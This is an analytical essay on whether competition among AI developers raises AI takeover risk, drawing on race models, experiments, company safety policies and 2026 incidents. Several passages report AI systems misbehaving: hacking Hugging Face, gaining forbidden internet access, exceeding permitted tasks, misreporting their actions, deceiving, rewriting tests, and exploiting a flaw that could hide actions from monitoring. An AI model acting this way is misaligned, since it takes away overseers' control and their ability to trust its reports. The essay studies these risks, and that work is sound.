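In Gan's model, if every company publishes every capability finding immediately, the companies choose the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone having to enforce that pace. No company can get ahead, so none has a reason to race for the prize. Each company's research also moves all of them forward together, so each company weighs any danger its research adds against a benefit that everyone shares.

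Gan doesn't expect real publication to work this well. Any delay before publishing gives a company a temporary lead, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, nobody takes any precautions when rivals are equally capable and one of them can still get ahead by cutting corners. Publication could create these conditions, so partial openness could be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness.

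### How far to trust Gan's numbers

The 75 per cent for racing is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability, and he describes the inputs as illustrative. With a starting probability of 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule gives 3.8 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. This gap has the same form as the feedback into takeover risk, *p*<sub>bad</sub> − *p*<sub>good</sub>, but it is not an estimate of how much the actual AI race adds to that risk.

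The model does not fit for some inputs. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes companies settle on spending half their computing power on capability. The danger then falls within so few months that moving faster greatly reduces exposure to it. If takeoff lasts nine months, a company whose rivals spend half would do better by either nearly stopping or going as fast as it can. The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because companies would then spend more than half even without a prize for speed.

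The race can continue despite either failure. When Gan shortens takeoff to nine or twelve months but keeps the contest as strong as in the main example, the companies race at maximum speed and the probability of catastrophe is 77 to 79 per cent.

### Racing when everyone expects to lose

One might expect developers to stop racing if the catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they wouldn't. Two countries or companies are each deciding whether to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first takes nearly all the gains. Deployment costs *I*, and the AI works with probability π. If it works, the developer gets its value *V*, and if not, both sides suffer a loss of *D*. Assuming that the loser gets nothing, their payoffs are:

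- Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels when a developer compares them. A developer deploys as soon as π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

In an invented example, an AI works with probability 0.9 and causes a catastrophe otherwise. If it works, the developer that deployed it gains 5. A catastrophe lowers each developer's payoff by 100, and deploying lowers the deployer's payoff by 1. The expected payoff is 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5 from deploying and −10 from letting the rival deploy. Each developer would therefore deploy rather than let the rival do so, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed.

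Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, a developer deploys whenever the AI is worth more than about 1.1, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 12.2. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the 12.2 threshold rises to about 112, while the 1.1 threshold stays the same. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which developers deploy against their own interests.

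Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They find that once there are enough firms, the firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In the Harris article, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

The problem gets worse if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a developer believes that its own AI would work with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.8. Letting the rival deploy would then give −20, while deploying its own AI would give −11 even if that AI were worth nothing. The developer would therefore deploy a worthless and dangerous system to keep its rival from deploying first. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". If the developer is right about both systems, and its rival really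 would have deployed, it has lowered the risk. But both developers can believe that they are the more careful one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

Sharing the gains could change these incentives. With the first set of numbers, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives at least 48 per cent of the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of a bargain between the United States and China uses a guaranteed share of 20 per cent, which would raise the value at which developers deploy from 1.1 to only about 1.9. On these assumptions, such a bargain would do little to slow the race, though it may be worth making for other reasons.

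The argument depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy with the same probability of catastrophe. Yet he also assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, so a rival that needed another year would deploy a safer AI, and the expected losses would no longer cancel. Waiting may also persuade the rival to wait. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already accelerating.

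### When danger makes developers slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that greater danger can stop a race. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. The further it goes beyond that point, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

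The alternative to racing is "pacing", in which firms that are level with each other advance only as fast as safety research does. This slows their profit growth. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 5 per cent a year if they raced, and safety research advances at 60 per cent of their top speed. Pacing reduces profit growth to 3 per cent a year, so the firms gain more from pacing than from racing only if racing carries a yearly risk equivalent to at least 2 per cent.

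When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is very high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of its rival, so one technology could lead to a race and another, equally dangerous, to pacing. Faster progress in safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan because in their model the danger comes from the most advanced AI, so the leading firm can reduce it by pausing. A rival that catches up can then pause for the same reason. In Tan's model, the catastrophe is just as likely if a developer holds back. Which model fits better depends on whether developers can see each other slow down and have time to respond.

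*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms deciding when to stop development for good. Past a certain level of danger, each would rather stop if the other does too, a preference that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both expressed in January 2026. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that level, because a firm that stops knows its rival will have no one left to keep up with and will stop too.

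If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first may fall too far behind before its rival finds out. Both firms may then never stop, which makes disaster certain. Distrust has a similar effect. If each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end.

Better monitoring doesn't always help. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection means a firm loses little by waiting until it has seen its rival stop, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

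These results count against keeping rivals ignorant of each other's progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the longer a firm can hide the capabilities of its internal systems, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use what they learn about rivals to cut corners but not to reciprocate a rival's restraint. AI companies make such choices repeatedly over several years, so the case for transparency is stronger than that model suggests.

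### Assumptions that could fail

Most of these models require a trade-off between speed and safety, but some safety work also improves the product. Companies have a commercial reason to stop a coding system from rewriting its tests, because the fix makes the system easier to sell as well as safer. Competition is more likely to reduce safety work whose benefits customers can't see, such as checking whether a system behaves well only because someone is testing it. That work also matters most for preventing takeover. Gan avoids part of the question by treating the amount of safety research as fixed. Serving customers earns nothing in his model, so a company free to choose would move the computing power it uses for them into safety. Real companies would be less willing to do this because they have customers to keep.

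For the speed of a race to do harm, slowing down also has to make AI safer. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows with time, and that it would grow at half the normal rate even without dedicated computing power. In the model, a year of research reduces the danger at each later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If safety researchers learned nothing during the extra time, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so racing companies would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. How much slowing down helps probably depends on how people use the time. Researchers may learn little about deceptive systems before anyone has built one capable of deception. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

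In these models, unlike in reality, developers also know how dangerous their AI is, or at least agree on the odds. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI researchers didn't know how hard AI would be to build, and so were effectively ignorant even of their own capabilities. Developers can now test their systems and compare them with their rivals', but they learn much more from this about what the systems can do than about what goals the systems have. With estimates of the chance of takeover as far apart as 1 and 90 per cent, a company can easily believe the one that suits it.

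Such mistakes can undo the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh find at high levels of danger. In their model, two firms slow down because both recognise the danger. If both wrongly believed the danger was small, they would race, as they do when it is small.

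## Whether competition lowers safety in practice

Researchers can't test whether competition makes AI developers less careful by comparing companies that face strong competition with similar ones that don't, because the few leading companies all compete with each other. The available evidence comes from experiments with volunteers and small language models, from the companies' own rules, and from what companies did in 2026 when their systems misbehaved.

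This evidence could support the claim that competition makes companies release AI sooner or check it less, or the claim that competition leads a company to release a misaligned system it would otherwise have repaired or held back. The first can be true without the second. For example, if a company cuts testing from eight weeks to four, and the four weeks it cut would have found nothing, customers get the same system a month earlier. An earlier release can still add to takeover risk by leaving less time for alignment research, as in Gan's model, but that effect is less direct.

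### Volunteers in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people in an online game. Each person played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. Games lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, which the two players shared if they tied.

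The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to lose all their earnings from the game. A winner who had chosen it in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

These differences greatly affect how much players can expect to earn. A player who chose Unsafe in all nine rounds against a rival who never did would earn about 122 points, including the prize. Allowing for the risk of losing everything, the average would be 109 points if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 49 if it is 60 per cent and 12 if it is 90 per cent. If both players always chose Safe, they would get 59 each.

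Yet participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that the two rates would differ. They had also planned to test whether people more willing to take risks would choose Unsafe more often, and found no sign that they did.

The clearest other pattern, found in an exploratory analysis, was that players responded to each other. When the two were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

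The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this pattern was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and their opponent Safe, the same estimates suggest that players took slightly more risks when ahead.

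Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't isolate the effect of one player's move on the other's. The design also limits what the study can show about takeover. Every participant had a rival, so the study doesn't show how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a takeover would ruin the careful player too.

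So the experiment gives some support to the idea that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another, but it doesn't show that competition lowers safety. Care may spread too, since participants were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms can restrain each other if each can see what the other is doing.

### Language models trained to win an audience

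Competition might also affect what an AI system learns. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. It wrote two versions of each, and twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

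The trained models then competed against the untrained originals on new material, and El and Zou used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check their output for false or harmful content. In one example, a product description for a watch case didn't include the case's material. The untrained model left it out too, while the model trained with text feedback advertised soft, flexible silicone.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 6.3 per cent increase means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of its contests, when equally good models would win 50 per cent each. It is not a change in the number of products sold. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The figures below all come from text feedback, and each row describes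 a single model.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Messages with the problem before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
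| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation almost tripled, but stayed below 5 per cent. The share fell for Llama's posts. Most of the other changes were about one percentage point or less.

El and Zou's explanation does not easily account for Qwen's sales pitches. Misrepresentation rose by about 40 per cent even though the trained model hardly won more often than the original. If customers weren't rewarding the false claims, something else about the training may have produced them. Researchers could test this by training a model on randomly chosen messages and checking whether it also starts making false claims.

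El and Zou also asked real people to compare pitches by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but doesn't show whether false claims were the reason.

The models were instructed to stay truthful, so their false claims are a small-scale form of misalignment, like the coding system that rewrites its tests. But a company with no rivals might also train a model to sell as much as possible. The danger comes from rewarding a system for pleasing people who can't check what it tells them. Competition probably gives companies more reason to do that, but El and Zou didn't vary the amount of competition. Making up the detail that a watch case is silicone is also very different from trying to escape human control.

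### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used to have a rule that, whatever other developers did, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The rule, as quoted by PC Gamer, was part of the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in 2023.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the earlier commitment with ones that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic said it faced a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also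 cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
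- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these includes a promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts its precautions the most. Anthropic could still choose to delay. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it has committed to explaining how its models compare with theirs. If this is a major reason for going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

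Anthropic's revision is the clearest documented case of competition changing a company's safety policy, because the company itself gives competition as a reason. However, companies have an incentive to blame rivals for changes they would like to make anyway. Anthropic also changed a promise about the future, and it wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The change is therefore evidence of a weaker commitment, but not yet of a less safe system.

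The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. But thezvi also credits the earlier policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks, an idea later adopted in American state laws. This suggests that competitors can copy each other's precautions as well as shortcuts.

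OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had planned for careless rivals ten months before Anthropic changed its rules. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The last condition limits how far OpenAI's standards could fall, but that limit could be very low, because the other developer might be the least careful in the world.

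Both companies compare the risk from their own systems with the risk that exists anyway, which makes more sense for misuse than for takeover. If terrorists can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model without safeguards adds little risk, whereas a second misaligned model adds its own chance of escaping control. Suppose each of two models independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a takeover (an invented figure). Releasing the second raises the total from 5 per cent to almost 10. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to rule out such a release, but only if the people applying it treat misalignment differently from misuse.

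### Less time for testing

There is little evidence about whether companies have cut their testing. In an article on OpenAI's 2025 framework, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. If those reports are right, they support the claim that companies check less, but a shorter review isn't always worse. OpenAI now runs automated tests on every model covered by the framework and adds slower investigations, such as work with outside experts, when it thinks they are needed. Automation could save weeks without missing anything, but it could also miss problems that a person would have noticed.

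Anthropic's history shows why a testing schedule alone is hard to interpret. In October 2024, the company began allowing six months of accumulated improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three. It said the shorter interval had made its teams focus on testing often rather than on testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. That may well be true, but a company that simply wanted to test less could give the same explanation. Outsiders could tell the difference only if they knew which problems the missing tests would have found.

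The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, OpenAI may have reorganised its staff for reasons unrelated to rivals, and the same people may still be doing the same tests elsewhere.

### What companies did when their systems misbehaved

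The strongest evidence against a simple race to the bottom comes from the second half of 2026. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also concluded that Astra, an upcoming system, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's framework.

In August OpenAI announced several restrictions, described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. It was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind, and much of its work on Astra had to wait until it met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed with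 their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs.

In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Late that month it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Astra sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Anthropic found that its models had breached real systems during tests, and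 it also paused some of its training.

These decisions were expensive, and they show that safety concerns can slow a company down. One meant giving up a major launch just before the company's own developer conference. The decisions also fit the models in which developers race when danger seems low and slow down when it becomes obvious, since OpenAI introduced its strictest measures after its systems had attacked someone or got past a barrier.

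For takeover, however, the most worrying system is one that behaves well until it is too late to stop it. OpenAI acted when GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, which shows that a company in a race can still respond to bad results. It doesn't show how hard the company looks for problems that its tests miss.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. It had planned to build the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, to handle longer tasks with less supervision, and customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A flaw that made the model more dangerous without bothering customers would have tested the company's restraint more.

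A company that shelves a release still has the model and can run it internally. The model that attacked Hugging Face had never been on sale, so the risky decision was to run it. As companies use AI more in their own research, the decision to train a system and run it internally may affect the risk of takeover more than the decision to sell it. Competition can also speed up this internal work, which customers can't see.

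The same events offer some evidence that AI capabilities advanced faster than the rules for managing them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the critical level and expected to update the document before reaching it. By August 2026 it believed that Astra might already be there, and it hadn't finished the update. A race could explain this, but a company without rivals could also have been surprised by how fast its models improved. Business Today reports that OpenAI acknowledged how quickly its models had improved at hacking, and that the attack had shown its earlier safety assumptions to be too weak.

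*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after its September pause, and disclosed this on 23 October. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

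In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. Rai mentions this alongside the shelved release. Both could be signs that competitive pressure is easing, but companies that feel unable to slow down alone, like those in Gan's model, would probably also call for everyone to slow down.

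None of these cases clearly supports the second claim, that competition has led a company to release a misaligned system it would otherwise have held back. Proving that would require something like an internal record showing that a company knew about a serious flaw, or skipped the test that would have found it, and went ahead because a rival was about to launch. Outsiders rarely see such records, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

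Alignment may also be a matter of degree. Rai reports that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, which implies that the predecessor showed some. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of safety and alignment that "there's a trade-off", and that the new model didn't quite meet the bar. Competition could reduce safety by gradually lowering that bar, even if no company ever decided to release a model it considered unsafe.

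### Why aviation became safer

Aircraft makers and airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer over the decades. For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt interviewed aviation experts to find out whether competition was pushing the industry to adopt AI recklessly. He found little evidence of a race to the bottom on safety, and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. The industry was introducing AI gradually, partly because of extensive safety regulations.

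When an airliner crashes, the news spreads worldwide within hours, and investigators can usually work out what went wrong. The manufacturer may lose orders, so it has a commercial reason to prevent crashes. A customer choosing between two AI models, however, can't see which of them has dangerous goals, and the developers may not know either.

A manufacturer also can't sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified it, so a careful company doesn't have to worry that a rival will skip the tests and reach the market first. Certification works much like the common rule in Gan's model. Developers of the most capable AI don't need a comparable certificate before they train a system or use it internally.

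Aviation also had time to learn from its failures. A crash may kill hundreds of people, but the industry survives, and the lessons usually still apply because airliners change slowly. AI companies had a similar chance to correct their mistakes in 2026, when their systems did limited damage. But the next generation of models may fail in new ways, and nobody would be in a position to learn from a successful takeover.

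Even aviation's safeguards can fail under competitive pressure. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in response to a more efficient aircraft from Airbus, and two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to the failures that led to the crashes. This is much closer to the second claim than anything in the public record on AI, because a company released a dangerous product partly to keep up with a rival. Regulators then grounded the aircraft while Boeing fixed it, for 20 months in the United States, but they could not withdraw a misaligned AI system in the same way if it had already copied itself onto other people's computers.

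## Whether concentrated control raises or lowers the risk

If competition makes developers less careful, an obvious remedy is to have fewer of them. A government could merge its country's leading AI companies into a single project, or one company could get so far ahead that it no longer had to worry about rivals. Either way, very few people would control the most capable AI. That would be dangerous even if the AI were perfectly aligned, because they could use it to rule everyone else. It is much less clear whether concentrating control would also make AI takeover more likely.

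*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) distinguishes concentration between AI projects from concentration within them. A merger of three companies reduces the number of projects, but the merged company might employ thousands of researchers and answer to a legislature. If the companies instead stay rivals and each chief executive replaces most of the staff with AI, the number of projects stays the same, but far fewer people could refuse an order.

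The argument that concentrated control makes takeover less likely has three parts:

- With fewer projects there is less competition, so developers have less reason to cut safety work.
- A project with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous stage and spend the time on alignment.
- A single project is easier to protect, so a dangerous model is less likely to fall into careless hands.

The opposite argument has five:

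- Fewer independent people can inspect a system or object to it.
- A secret project loses the help of most alignment researchers.
- People who want to seize power may accept a higher chance of losing control of their AI.
- Anyone who secretly makes an AI loyal to himself has to weaken checks that would also reveal the AI's own hidden goals.
- A misaligned system has fewer people to deceive.

### Merging the Western projects

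Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries combined their AGI development into one project. The race between Western companies would end, but this might not make AI much safer. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulators might have restrained separate companies without a merger. Competing companies also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference, though customers can't see an AI's hidden goals.

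Merging the West's AI projects could ease the race with China or make it worse. Pooling the West's chips might speed up its AI development and lengthen its lead, which would give it more room to slow down later. Forethought thinks a pause would be especially valuable between the arrival of human-level AI and superintelligence. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might be less inventive. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

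Suppose merging Western AI projects brings Western superintelligence forward by six months. If China's date doesn't move, the West's lead grows by six months, but the merged project has to wait six months just to give alignment researchers as much time as they would have had without the merger. If China responds with a merger that brings its date forward by eight months, the West's lead shrinks by two months and alignment researchers everywhere have less time. So the merger helps only if the project's leaders use the lead to wait. Forethought warns that waiting could be politically harder for a project whose purpose is to beat China.

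Even a long lead may not give a project enough time to align superintelligence. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, said that a few months would probably not be enough. He expected that developers would have to stop several times, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. He thought that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did all the research. If he is right, a project with a year's lead would need AI systems it could already trust to do much of the research.

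Better security would reduce takeover risk mainly by protecting the lead, since a rival that steals the latest model catches up at once and may run it with fewer precautions. A single project has fewer security systems that could fail, and it could use the government's best protection. But it is also a more valuable target, so Forethought thinks it might attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. A big enough project could even have more staff and buildings for spies to get into than several smaller projects combined. The government could also help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

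Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mostly because it would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely. Forethought doesn't expect a merger to reduce takeover risk significantly, but stresses that it could easily be wrong. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent. A merger that cut takeover risk by a tenth would therefore lower it by less than one percentage point on Forethought's estimate, but by nine points on Colbourn's estimate of 90 per cent. Someone who shares Colbourn's view could reasonably tolerate much more concentration of power for the same proportional cut in risk.

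### The Manhattan Trap

China's reaction matters most if a national project openly aims for superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for starting such a project are also reasons not to start it. Supporters assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which would have to include a way round other countries' nuclear deterrents. They also assume that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

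If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have reason to steal the project's work or attack its data centres. If spying succeeds, China keeps up and the United States has a close race instead of a lead. If spying fails, China may use force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, and none of them helps much:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to hurry.
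- The United States might hide the project, but a project of this size would need huge data centres that are hard to conceal.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

A decisive advantage would also make it harder to keep control of the AI. An AI system that could defeat every other country's army could presumably defeat the army of the country that built it. Gaining such an advantage would probably require AI to improve very rapidly, because other countries could catch up or intervene if it improved gradually. Rapid improvement would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

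A government might still go ahead. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers being at China's mercy as bad as human extinction, so it builds, which halves the risk to the nation as it sees it. But if a Chinese system also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the risk of AI takeover would be only 2 per cent if the United States held back, so building makes takeover five times as likely.

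Katzke and Futerman think countries can avoid this because each would rather hold back than race, as long as the other does the same. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in their paper, read in the usual way, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would contradict their explanation.) A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better if *q* is above 1/9 (about 11 per cent), so inspections wouldn't have to be very reliable.

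The result depends on how much winning is worth. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *q* would have to be above 50 per cent. If it were worth more than 10, each country would race even if it knew that the other wouldn't. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because the winner would have risked war and loss of control, and because whoever ran the project could overthrow the winner's own democracy. But a leader who expected to run the project might not see that overthrow as a drawback. The more one person stands to gain from the project, the less the country's interest in restraint will influence the decision.

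*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A different approach is for rival governments to develop AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines such joint development. This would reduce the number of racers, but it could still provoke China if it were not a member.

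China may not react as strongly as Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that its leaders may regard as science fiction. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop an AI programme. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very rapidly. But even without an attack, an American project would make takeover more likely if China responded by speeding up its own work and taking fewer precautions.

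### Fewer people to notice a flaw

Merging AI projects could increase the number of people who examine each system. Companies don't normally let a rival's staff inspect their unreleased models, so three secretive companies have three small groups, each examining a different system. A merger could put all three groups to work on the same one. But they would lose their independence, because they would all answer to the same leaders. Forethought points out that fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. An employee who disagreed with the leaders would also find it harder to leave for a competitor.

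Secrecy has a more direct effect. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo (2025) predicts that the first developer of AGI will keep it secret for months while using it to build even more powerful systems. By AGI he means AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies already waited about three to nine months to announce a new capability after developing it. Fear of a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown would give them more reason to wait with AGI.

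Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for aligning the system and checking that they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. They might learn, for example, that a redesign could let researchers monitor the system's high-level thoughts, but would take a lot of time and money, make the system less powerful, and perhaps not work. It would be convenient for them to conclude that the system was probably fine already. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned.

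Kokotajlo suggests giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company uses internally. Companies would also publish their arguments that those models are safe and let employees criticise those arguments in public. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The same small group would still make the decisions, but it would hear from many more people first.

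A thousand times as many researchers wouldn't find a thousand times as many problems, because they would often find the same ones. A system that behaves well whenever someone tests it could also fool them all. But outsiders have no launch to protect and may try things the company's staff haven't thought of. The weaknesses METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI are good evidence that outsiders can find gaps in a company's defences, though not that they can find a system's hidden goals.

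Openness can also help rivals catch up, which is why Kokotajlo used to oppose it. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what American companies are doing. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Competing American companies probably can't spy on each other as effectively as a government can, so the comparison works less well for them. In some of the models of AI races, partial openness also makes a close race more dangerous.

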